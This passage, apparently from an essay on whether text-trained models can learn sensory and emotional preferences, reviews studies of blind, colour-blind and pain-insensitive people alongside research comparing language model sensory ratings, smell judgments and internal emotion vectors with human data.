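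Blind people's knowledge of visible things also seems to be less uniform. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) analysed recordings of 22 people blind from birth and 26 sighted people, who had spent a minute describing the meaning of each word in a series. The blind people moved from one property to the next less predictably when describing things known mostly by sight, such as penguins. Differences also appear in early childhood. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 blind children were less likely to say highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", than sighted children with equally large vocabularies. Blind adults use these words normally, so a missing sense seems to make them harder, but not impossible, to learn.

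Brain imaging suggests that sighted people have two forms of colour knowledge and blind people have one of them. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) scanned sighted people and people blind from birth or early life while they thought about the colours of fruit and vegetables. In both groups, foods of similar colour produced similar patterns of activity in a region towards the front of the temporal lobe. Only sighted people also showed such patterns in a part of the visual cortex that responds to colour. Ostarek and Bottini describe another experiment, in which sighted and blind people judged how similar colour words were. Brain activity reflected these similarities in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related areas of blind people.

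The scans show which areas are active, but not what the activity does or how it feels, so they cannot establish that the form blind people lack is what Mary gains when she sees a tomato. Experiments that disrupt vision give better evidence of what the visual form is for. When sighted people look at meaningless visual noise, they get worse at answering questions such as whether a table is round, but not whether it is furniture. So sighted people apparently use their visual system to answer some questions about how things look. Blind people answer many of the same questions without it, which led Ostarek and Bottini to conclude that re-creating sensory experience is not strictly necessary for thinking about colour.

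### What colours feel like

Finding a colour warm, sad or exciting is closer to having a preference than knowing that bananas are yellow is. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) describes a small study in which 12 people blind from birth rated colours much as sighted people do on many such scales, though their ratings varied a good deal from person to person. Blind people tend to call red hot and blue cold, for instance. According to Campbell and her colleagues, the contexts in which colour words appear predict both blind and sighted people's ratings, so a model trained on text has access to the same clues.

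Most people also say that red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues asked 46 sighted people and 46 blind people which colour is heavier (*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, 2018). The blind participants had all lost their sight before the age of three and had no memory of colour. The paper's statistics imply that 42 of the sighted people and 31 of the blind people chose red. Language therefore seems to be enough to create the association, but seeing colours makes it stronger or more widespread. The blind participants' answers would correctly predict the most common sighted answer, but underestimate how many sighted people give it.

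First-hand experience gave people no such advantage when the researchers asked whether a boulder is sweet or sour. By the same calculation, 38 blind people and 32 sighted people said sour, although both groups presumably had experience of sourness and boulders. The difference between the groups was not significant.

Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) studied emotions more directly in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. They tested 64 men born with red-green colour blindness and 66 men without it. Colour-blind men can tell fewer colours apart, and may confuse red with brown or pink with grey. Each participant saw 12 colours, either as words or as patches on a screen, and chose which of 20 emotions went with each. The main comparison included only the 105 men whose colour vision was clearly either normal or deficient.

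The choices of colour-blind men correlated with those of men with full colour vision at 0.82 for words and 0.80 for patches. These figures could hardly have been higher, since even among men with full colour vision, the correlation between those who saw words and those who saw patches was only 0.83. More than half of each group linked red with love and anger, yellow with joy, and brown with disgust. Purple was an exception, with correlations below 0.1 for both words and patches. No pairing of purple with an emotion differed significantly between the groups, but with about 25 to 30 men in each, the study could have missed small or moderate differences.

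The patches are the better test of whether seeing matters, because they looked different to the two groups. Colour-blind men gave them almost the same names as everyone else, so they may have named each patch and remembered what people say about that colour. But this can't fully explain their answers, because the emotions they chose for patches matched those they chose for words less well (0.74) than among other men (0.83). The gap was wider for green (0.46 against 0.76). How a colour looked to colour-blind men apparently had some influence on the emotions they associated with it.

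An association also differs from a preference. A man can associate black with sadness and wear it every day because he likes it. Jonauskaite and colleagues cite earlier work in which colour-blind people do differ from others in their colour preferences. If that is right, a colour-blind man can know what other people feel about red and green without sharing their liking for either.

### Judging pain one has never felt

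People with congenital insensitivity to pain, unlike those with pain asymbolia, feel no pain when they burn a hand or break a bone. If understanding another person's wish to avoid pain required having felt pain, they should find that wish very hard to understand.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) compared patients born unable to feel pain with other people. When the patients read descriptions of imaginary painful situations, their ratings of how much each would hurt did not differ from other people's. They were also about as ready as others to see pain in facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they rated the pain significantly lower, and their ratings varied more from person to person. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

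The first task is the most like learning from text, and the patients did as well as anyone on it. People talk about common injuries often enough for a listener to learn which are worse. The silent clips are harder because the viewer has to judge from the look of a particular blow or fall how much it would hurt. A person who has felt similar blows can draw on the memory, but most of these patients had no such memories. If learning a preference means understanding it, this result supports premise 4 (that to learn a preference one must know what it depends on) more strongly than any other result in these studies.

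However, some patients did much better than others. Those who scored higher on emotional empathy, the tendency to respond to other people's feelings, gave higher pain ratings for both the faces and the clips. People with normal pain showed no such link. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that a patient with enough empathy can fully recognise suffering he has never felt. So experience of pain may be the usual way to judge a silent injury, but not the only way. The low ratings also may not have been mistakes, because the researchers compared them with those of other viewers, and viewers who wince at a clip may overestimate how much it hurt the person in it.

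In a second study, Danziger and other colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people as they watched people in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that two brain areas that respond to a person's own pain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, were active in both groups. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers interpreted this to mean that patients used perspective-taking to make up for being unable to simulate the sensation.

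Temporarily dulling people's pain has a different effect from their never having felt it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* found that when hypnosis reduced people's own pain, their brains also responded less to pain in others. This resembles the experiments with visual noise. People who have a sense use it when they think about what others feel or see, and disrupting the sense affects that thinking. People who have always lacked it may have had years to develop another method. A text-trained model has never had a sense to lose, so people born without one are the better comparison.

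### Other senses and first-hand feelings

Even people who lack a sense differ from a language model in ways that make their success at learning from language less surprising. A blind person can connect colours to things she can perceive. Locke described a blind man who thought scarlet must be like the sound of a trumpet, and a blind person who is told that red is hot has felt heat. The brain scans showed blind people's colour knowledge in language-related areas, which is evidence against the idea that they store all of it as sensory comparisons. But such comparisons may still have helped them acquire it. Colour-blind men have an even greater advantage, because they see some colours and can use them to imagine the rest.

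The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red the way everyone learns about quarks or justice, through words. The comparison works well for facts about red but less well for preferences that depend on how red looks, because people have no preferences about how quarks look.

The model has a large advantage over all these people because it is trained on far more language than anyone could hear in a lifetime. Blind people's trouble with animal colours may reflect how rarely anyone tells them that flamingos are pink, and a model's training text will include that fact many times. So their mistakes, like their successes, may not carry over to a model.

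The most important difference concerns valence, or how good or bad something feels. None of the people in these studies had to learn from words alone what it is for something to feel bad. A blind person who reads that people find a colour soothing has been soothed by other things. People with congenital insensitivity to pain know fear, grief and disgust, and doctors have described one patient whose only pain was tension headaches. If they are told that a burn is agonising, they can think of the worst they have felt and suppose that a burn is at least as bad. If premise 3 is true, a text-trained model has no bad feeling of its own to start from.

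## How language models represent sensory concepts

Blind people can draw on their other senses when they learn about colour from language. If premise 3 is true, a text-trained model has no senses, so it is a stricter test of how much language alone can teach about them. Much of the research is about which sensations people find similar. This matters for preferences because people use similarity to judge things they haven't tried, as with anchovies and Vegemite.

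### Comparing a model with people

Researchers mainly use two measures. The simpler one is to ask people and a model to rate the same words, and then correlate the ratings. Suppose both rate how strongly people experience three things by smell and by taste, from 0 to 5:

| | Smell (people) | Taste (people) | Smell (model) | Taste (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Noodles | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
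| Roses | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This imaginary model's smell ratings are identical to people's, so the correlation is 1. Its taste ratings are the exact reverse of people's, so the correlation is −1.

The other measure, representational similarity analysis, compares the distances between words, treating each word's ratings as coordinates. In people's ratings, pasta and noodles differ by 1 on smell and by 1 on taste, so the distance is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. Roses are 5.4 from pasta and 5 from noodles. The researchers then correlate people's distances with the model's.

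*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses pasta, noodles and roses to explain why distances between concepts are worth measuring. Pasta and roses may both smell strongly, but people find pasta more similar to noodles because the two also look and taste alike. Ratings of smell alone would not show this.

But comparing distances can miss a serious mistake. The imaginary model has the same three distances as people, so it gets a perfect score even though it has the tastes reversed. The same thing happened when pleasure and pain were swapped. A model could therefore represent which tastes are alike without representing which ones people like.

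### Tones, colours and tastes

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines how much text can reveal about human senses. The researchers asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar various pairs of sensations are, using prompts with no pictures or sounds. For colours, they gave hex codes, such as #FF0000 for red, and asked for a rating from 0 to 1. Each prompt also included three pairs that people had already rated. They averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

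The correlations between model and human judgments reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both colour and loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste, and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes an oboe sound different from a violin playing the same note. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because people's judgments were inconsistent. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The researchers collected the data for consonants and pitch themselves, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data.

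A plot of GPT-4's colour judgments formed the colour wheel, as a plot of blind people's answers had. GPT-3's pitch judgments formed a spiral in which each turn was an octave. Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at that interval.

The differences between the six domains may depend less on the senses than on how easily people can describe the sensations. Pitch, loudness and colour can be written as numbers, and a model could do fairly well by assuming that close numbers stand for similar sensations. To get the octave right, it would also have to know that doubling a note's frequency produces a similar-sounding note, but books about music explain this. Tastes and instruments have only names, such as "quinine" and "bassoon". The human taste data recorded how often people mistook one flavour for another. Few people write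 about confusing a salt substitute with salt, so it is unsurprising that the models did worse on taste.

The models also learned colour distinctions specific to particular languages. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 used both when the researchers asked it in Russian to name colour codes. But its colour names didn't always match people's. In English, "turquoise" was its most common name for 46 of 330 colour samples, but people's most common name for only 15.

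A language model processes text in a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) examined the activity in these layers, because a model might give good answers about colour by repeating what it has read about the colour wheel. They gave several small open models short prompts about a colour, tone or taste, recorded the activity at every layer, and measured the distances between the resulting patterns. In the middle layers, colours formed a circle and tones formed an arc. These arrangements were weak in the early layers and faded again towards the end. Tastes were also arranged roughly as they are in human perception, but the distances between particular tastes matched less well.

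This is good evidence that models represent relations between sensations, because the prompts contained no human ratings that could have suggested the arrangement. It doesn't show that a model perceives anything, as Singh and Chopra acknowledge.

### Which senses a word involves

Studies of similarity usually cover a few dozen sensations, but Xu and colleagues compared models with people on 4,442 words, including abstract ones such as "justice". Non-sensory ratings covered qualities such as how large, exciting or good something is. Sensory ratings covered how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and motor ratings covered how much they experience it through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, torso or head. When first asked for sensory ratings, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers then changed "do you experience"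 to "do human beings experience".

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which all date from 2023. For each model and each rating scale, they asked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another:

| Kind of rating | Scales | Comparisons | No detectable shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 6 | 24 | 4 |
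| Motor | 5 | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. Its taste ratings matched individual people's ratings about as well as those people's ratings matched one another, while among the senses it did worst on hearing.

The results for distances between words were more mixed. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both the sensory and motor scales. So even in 2023, how much difficulty a model had with the senses depended a lot on the model. Xu and colleagues later found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

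Models from early 2026 do much better on the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares 21 models' ratings of how strongly they relate 751 nouns to 14 qualities with people's ratings. The average correlation on the five sensory scales was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.85 for GPT-5.4. The paper estimates the agreement between separate panels of people across all 14 scales at 0.78 by one method and 0.89 by another, so these models have little room to improve.

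Size seems to explain much of the difference. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the average sensory correlation rose from −0.09 for the smallest to 0.33 for a medium-sized one and 0.70 for the largest. The leading models still did poorly on the only motor scale, self-motion, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39. With just one scale, it is hard to tell whether they have a general problem with bodily action or interpreted this question differently from people.

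High scores on these ratings don't require much information about what sensations are like. A model can do well by associating taste with coffee but not with carpets. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone likes the taste of coffee. They are useful mainly for checking whether a model can identify which senses matter to a choice. People choosing a blanket will probably care how it feels, and those choosing a candle may care how it smells.

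### Sensory information in word statistics

Text contains information about the senses even when it doesn't describe a sensation. A simple program can represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. "Breakfast" presumably appears near words for eating and cooking, which strongly suggests that people taste it.

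Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, measured how much of this information word vectors contain. They collected ratings of 3,000 Mandarin words from 378 people, on the same six senses and five kinds of action as Xu's study. They then took existing word vectors, built from Chinese text alone, and fitted a simple formula to predict a word's ratings from its vector. They tested the formula only on words left out of the fitting.

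The correlation between the predictions and people's ratings averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 out of 5 for taste, and the formula predicted 3.0. They rated "longing" 4.2 for sensations inside the body, and the formula predicted 3.6. Distances between words calculated from the predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with distances calculated from people's ratings. Word vectors are far cruder than a modern language model, so a good deal of this information must be fairly easy to extract from text.

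The figure for taste is low partly because of how the researchers measured it. More than 80% of the words had a taste rating below 1, because most things have no taste. The correlation depends on the order of all the words, so a formula can score lower for ranking "Tuesday" above "justice" even though neither has a taste. Taste and smell did comparatively well on another measure, the share of variation in the ratings that the formula accounts for. But Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that people find tastes and smells hard to describe, which would leave less about them in the text.

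A large model can extract much finer distinctions than whether people taste something. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied LLaMA3-70B, trained only to predict text and with no post-training. They used its internal representations to predict how people rate things on 52 combinations of category and feature, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.

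The model did less well when people judged from pictures. In one test, it predicted which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out, and it was right 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the highest achievable score was about 68% because people differ in their choices. The largest errors came when people had chosen by colour or texture. Colour was also the hardest feature of animals for blind people. Both results may occur because people seldom mention what everyone can see.

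### What training on people's ratings adds

A model that rates sensory words badly may lack the relevant knowledge, or may have it but not use it when asked for a rating. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, then tested it on 1,572 other words. Training raised the correlation between the distances between words in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings from 0.192 to 0.724. On seven of the eleven individual scales, the correlation after training exceeded 0.8, but for taste it rose only from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute the result for taste to the same shortage of words for things with a taste that affected the Chinese ratings.

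One reading is that the knowledge was already in the model and training brought it out. The strongest evidence for this is that the model improved on words whose ratings it had never seen. The training ratings showed how much people hear, see and touch some things, but the model had to infer which other things were similar. The improvement also transferred between languages. Training on English ratings raised the model's agreement with Dutch speakers from 0.125 to 0.641. Training on Dutch ratings of the six senses improved its ratings of actions in English from 0.105 to 0.345, although the Dutch ratings did not cover actions.

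Chlapanis and colleagues found something similar without any such training. They searched two small Gemma models for features, which are internal patterns of activity that tend to respond to a particular kind of content. The models were poor at giving sensory ratings, but they contained features whose activity tracked people's ratings on every scale, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8 on most. The researchers picked the best match from a pool of candidates, which probably makes the match look closer than it is. Even so, the result suggests that a model can represent how strongly people associate a word with a sense and still give an inaccurate rating when asked.

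On the other reading, the raters supplied the knowledge. People with bodies produced every rating, and the model needed thousands of them. Wu and colleagues also found that the words GPT-4o-mini rated most accurately before training were not the ones it rated most accurately afterwards. If training had only strengthened knowledge the model already had, one might expect the ranking of words by accuracy to stay much the same. The researchers conclude that training reorganised the model's representations and corrected the worst errors most.

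But the changed order has a simpler explanation. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings, which is hard to attribute to ignorance of what people can see. The model may have used the scale in an unusual way, perhaps by giving high ratings only to words about seeing. Training would then have corrected how it used the scale, and the ratings that had been most distorted would have improved most.

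Another experiment by Wu's team supports this explanation. They trained a copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about the senses from *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), such as which fruit has the roughest skin and which food is least likely to taste bitter. Yang's team had found that such training raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the questions from 58% to 79%. In Wu's study, it barely improved the model's ratings. If training on human answers mainly gave a model new knowledge of sensations, that knowledge should have helped with both tasks.

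GPT-4o-mini seems to have learned from the raters how to turn what it already represented into numbers. The ratings were probably like the marks on a thermometer, which let people read a temperature the instrument already responds to. One could test this by training the model on fewer words. If 50 rated words worked nearly as well as 2,358, the raters could hardly have supplied most of the information it used to rate the other words.

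### Whether training on pictures helps

If the main obstacle is that text leaves out how things look, training on images should help most with sight. Xu and colleagues found signs that it does. GPT-4, which had trained on images, had its largest advantage over GPT-3.5, which had not, on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and for 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM 2.

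However, GPT-4 was also more capable in other ways. Marjieh and colleagues also compared it with its predecessors, and found that its correlation with people was higher by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste. Training on pictures can't easily explain the improvement for pitch, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the gains to richer training text. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), Lee, Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to rate how strongly people experience 3,611 words through each sense. GPT-4o handles sound and video as well as text and images, but its ratings were no closer to people's than GPT-4's were. This is weak evidence about the effect of pictures, since GPT-4 had trained on them too.

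The fairest comparisons are between a model and a version of it that developers trained further on images. Yang and colleagues tested four such pairs on their 1,400 questions, and the image-trained versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. But on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, it scored 92% and people scored 88%. Its low overall score came from the visual questions, many of which required working out how a shape would look after being rotated, folded or cut. So its main weakness was in spatial reasoning and had little to do with a lack of sensations.

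The ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected also include models of the same family and similar size. The text-only Qwen 3 8B averaged 0.81 on the sensory scales, while the image-trained Qwen 3-VL 8B averaged 0.30. Image training may not have caused the gap, since the two models could differ in other ways, but it isn't necessary for a high score.

Studies that compare models with human brain activity also disagree, with some earlier work on single words finding a closer match for image-trained models and other work finding a closer match for text-only ones. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compares matched pairs of image-trained and text-only models with people reading ordinary text. The image-trained models better predicted when readers' eyes would jump back to earlier words, but both kinds matched the readers' brain scans about equally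 well.

These effects may be small because models don't use what they learn from pictures when they read. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested this by asking models to count the rectangles and trapeziums drawn by computer code. The code lists the end points of each line in a jumbled order. A sighted person given only the code would probably sketch or imagine the lines, because the shapes are much easier to count in a picture. The image-trained models were good at counting shapes in pictures, but with code alone they did no better than the text-only models they came from.

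Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of one image-trained model to reproduce, from code alone, the internal activity that the original had when given both the code and the picture. The copy became better at counting shapes from code, even in drawings more complex than those it had trained on. Mary lacked a similar ability in her room, where she could not picture a mustard sofa against a violet wall. If the method also works for colours, a model might use it to judge combinations that nobody has written about. But the model would need pictures to learn from, and there are no pictures of nausea or the smell of ammonia.

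Models may also learn much of the same thing from text and pictures. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text and found that their representations partly matched. The match survived changes to a picture's appearance but collapsed when objects were removed from the picture or the words of its caption were scrambled. So the two kinds of model seem to share mainly knowledge of what is in a scene. A preference for one of two otherwise identical sofas because of its colour depends on the part of their representations that doesn't match.

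### Using sensory knowledge without being asked

A model that rates sensory words well may still leave out sensory experience when the prompt doesn't mention it. Chlapanis and colleagues tested this by giving models abstract nouns and asking for the first four properties or situations that came to mind. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. They sorted the answers into categories, such as sensory experiences, emotions and word associations, and compared how often each category came up for each word.

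Two panels of people would correlate at about 0.97 on this task, but no model exceeded 0.38, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Larger models did no better than small ones. Models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and other inner states less often. They mentioned sensory experiences about as often as people, but for different words. A second experiment also included concrete words, on which the best model reached 0.53, still far below the agreement between people.

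Post-training may cause part of the gap, because a chatbot rewarded for informative answers might define a word when a person would recall a concert. Even so, the result is some evidence that models have the same weakness as the blind people who could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't sort them by colour.

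## How language models represent pleasantness and emotion

Sensory ratings of words don't show whether a model represents what people like. Knowing what people like is different from choosing it and from enjoying it. A perfumer who has lost her sense of smell may still know that most people love vanilla, and may keep buying vanilla candles for herself out of habit, but she no longer enjoys them. Similarly, a language model could represent what people like, or have an internal state that steers its own choices, without feeling anything.

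### Which of two smells people prefer

Smells are a hard test of whether a model has learned from text what people like, because people have trouble describing smells. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 configurations of language models on 1,010 questions about smell. Some configurations are the same model with more or less time to reason. In 175 of the questions, the model had to say which of two molecules smells more pleasant to people, and rate the pleasantness of each from 0 to 100. The correct answers came from people's average ratings in an earlier study. For example, people gave ethyl hexanoate an average of 79 and 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde 30. GPT-5 Pro gave them 90 and 55, so it had the order right but made the gap too small.

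The models picked the more pleasant molecule in 70% to 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.60 with people's. More capable models did hardly any better. The best and worst scores differed by only eight pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B, which came last on the whole benchmark, scored 72%. All 21 configurations got the same 104 pairs right and the same 25 wrong, probably because they had learned similar facts and mistakes from similar text. The questions tested whether the models knew what people like, and did not test whether a model would choose a molecule for itself or enjoy it.

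Makri and colleagues asked every question in two forms, one with the molecules' names and one with their structural formulas. The formulas are strings such as CCCCCC(=O)OCC that list a molecule's atoms and how they connect. Names gave higher overall accuracy in every configuration, by about 7 percentage points on average and by 19 for Llama 3.3 70B. Pleasantness was one of the tasks where names helped most. Both forms identify the same molecule, so the difference probably comes from the models' training text. Writers on food and perfume use "ethyl hexanoate" in the same sentence as "fruity", but few people discuss a smell next to a formula. The models are nearly the reverse of Broad's archangel, who knew the structure of ammonia but not its smell, because they were trained on descriptions of many smells but are less good at working out a smell from a structure.

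The strongest models did almost as well when they had only the formula. They may have reasoned from the structure, or worked out the name and recalled what people say about it. A name can help a lot. In one of the few correct uses of "spicy", a model linked the name 1,2-dihydroperillaldehyde to perillaldehyde, which it associated with a cumin-like spiciness. Eleven of the 21 configurations did not apply "spicy" to any of the nine molecules it fits.

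The models did much worse at judging mixtures. They rated how similar two mixtures of up to ten molecules smell, on a four-point scale from strongly similar to strongly dissimilar.

| Task (with names) | Guessing | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant of two molecules | 50% | 70–75% |
| More intense of two molecules | 50% | 65–75% |
| Food or material with a given set of aroma molecules | 25% | 47–80% |
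| Similarity of two mixtures | 25% | 18–35% |

No model correctly identified more than 11 of the 50 pairs of mixtures that people found similar. The models judged similarity mainly by the number of molecules the two mixtures shared. Among pairs that people found similar, the models were right about 85% of the time when the pair shared nine molecules and almost never when it shared two or fewer. But 9 of the 25 pairs that people found most alike shared no molecules.

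The models did well when they had to name a food from its aroma molecules, so mixtures as such are not the obstacle. Given nine molecules, three leading models correctly chose melon over cheese, bread and strawberry. Food chemists have published lists of what gives melon its smell, but hardly anyone has described the blends that researchers mixed for their experiments. The people who judged those blends could also smell them, and a person who had only the chemical names would probably do badly too.

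A system can judge mixtures without smelling them. Makri and colleagues cite a specialised program, POMMIX, which uses the structures of molecules to predict how alike people will find the smells of two mixtures. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with people's judgments, compared with about 0.35 for the language models. The language models seem to lack information that people rarely put into words. This limits how far they can predict preferences for new smells, but it gives little support to premise 4, that to learn a preference one must know what it depends on.

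### Maps of emotion inside a model

Researchers have also looked for pleasantness in models' internal activity. Most of this work concerns emotions, which people write about far more than smells. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on each story and averaged it over all the stories about the same emotion. The stories covered 100 topics, so details specific to one topic, such as the boats in a story about a sad fisherman, have little effect on the average.

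They then subtracted the average for all the emotions from the average for each one. If one of the numbers that make up the activity averages 5 over the sad stories and 2 over all the stories, it becomes 3. The resulting list of numbers is the emotion vector for "sad". They also removed patterns that vary a lot in text with no emotional content.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great, that Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and that they would like help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same.

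Sofroniew and colleagues mapped the 171 vectors by first finding the direction along which the vectors differ most. Joy and contentment lay towards one end, and fear and sadness towards the other. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along this direction correlated with valence at 0.81. Positions along the next most important direction correlated at 0.66 with arousal, which is how intense or activated a state is. Rage and excitement are high in arousal, while serenity and gloom are low. The researchers did not find these results surprising, and expected that a much simpler program might produce a similar map from the emotion words alone.

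Because Claude wrote the stories, the map could partly reflect Claude's own idea of how to write about emotions. Sun, Yan and colleagues avoided this in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) by using 211,225 texts that people had labelled with emotions. They made vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1-8B, then combined the main directions in which the vectors differed into one axis for valence and one for arousal. To test the axes, they placed 44,728 English words on them and compared the positions with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on context. The word "crowd", for example, could describe people sleeping on a beach or storming a palace.

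Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mapped emotions by how easily a simple program could distinguish them using a model's internal activity. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. But the study used only comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, fewer than one in five, so the maps may be more orderly than the models' usual representations of emotion.

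Choi and Weber also built their maps from distances and then rotated them to fit the human ratings. Distances alone cannot show which end of a map is the pleasant one, just as they cannot reveal a swap of pleasure and pain. Sun and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they steered the model, adding a vector to its internal activity while it was running. Adding the valence axis made the model's writing more positive by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and subtracting it made the writing more negative by 0.73. So the model uses the two ends of the axis differently, and in the expected directions.

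These maps are good evidence that models represent how pleasant people find different emotions. A novelist needs the same knowledge to write about a character whose feelings she doesn't share. The maps are also coarse. A correlation of 0.71 over tens of thousands of words mostly reflects large differences, such as that between "holiday" and "funeral". The patient in the opening example must choose between two unpleasant states, and a model could place both at the unpleasant end without representing which is worse.

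### From emotion vectors to choices

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the emotion vectors affect what Claude itself prefers. The experiment had four steps.

1. They wrote 64 activities, some appealing, some dull and some harmful.
2. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for every pair in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.
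3. They asked the model how it would feel about each activity, and measured how active each emotion vector was as it read the activity's description. Activity of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and activity of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.
4. They divided the activities into two halves and repeated the choices, this time adding an emotion vector whenever the model read about an activity in the first half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

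On the Elo scale used in chess, a player who gains 212 points on a previously equal opponent would win about 77% of their games, and one who loses 303 points would win about 15%. The researchers tested the effect of adding 35 vectors in all. The more closely a vector had tracked the model's preferences, the more adding it shifted them, with a correlation of 0.85.

Adding the vectors shows that these states can steer what the model chooses. This is a much better test than the correlations in the third step, which could not have shown that the vectors influence choices. A description of fraud might activate "hostile" in any model that understands it, even if the activation had nothing to do with the model turning the activity down.

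It is less clear that the vectors work like moods. The researchers added each vector only while the model was reading about particular activities, such as "format data into tables", so steering may have changed how attractive those activities seemed rather than the model's mood. Similarly, a restaurant can sell more of a dish by describing it in more appetising words, without cheering up the diners.

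Most of the model's preferences seem to come from human writing. The version that had only been pretrained ranked the activities much as the finished assistant did, except that the assistant ranked harmful ones lower. The model's choices are still poor evidence of what people enjoy. The activities are things an assistant might do, and a choice may reflect what people like, what a helpful assistant in a story would say, or what the developers rewarded.

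*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Gemma-3-27B that tracked how much the model preferred each task. Strengthening the pattern could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. But removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the pattern can't be the whole mechanism behind them. The same kind of steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model.

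Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. They did not study whether it has subjective experience, and they say their results do not show that it feels anything. They also point to several differences from human emotion. The same vectors are active whether the emotion belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model also has no racing heart or stress hormones.

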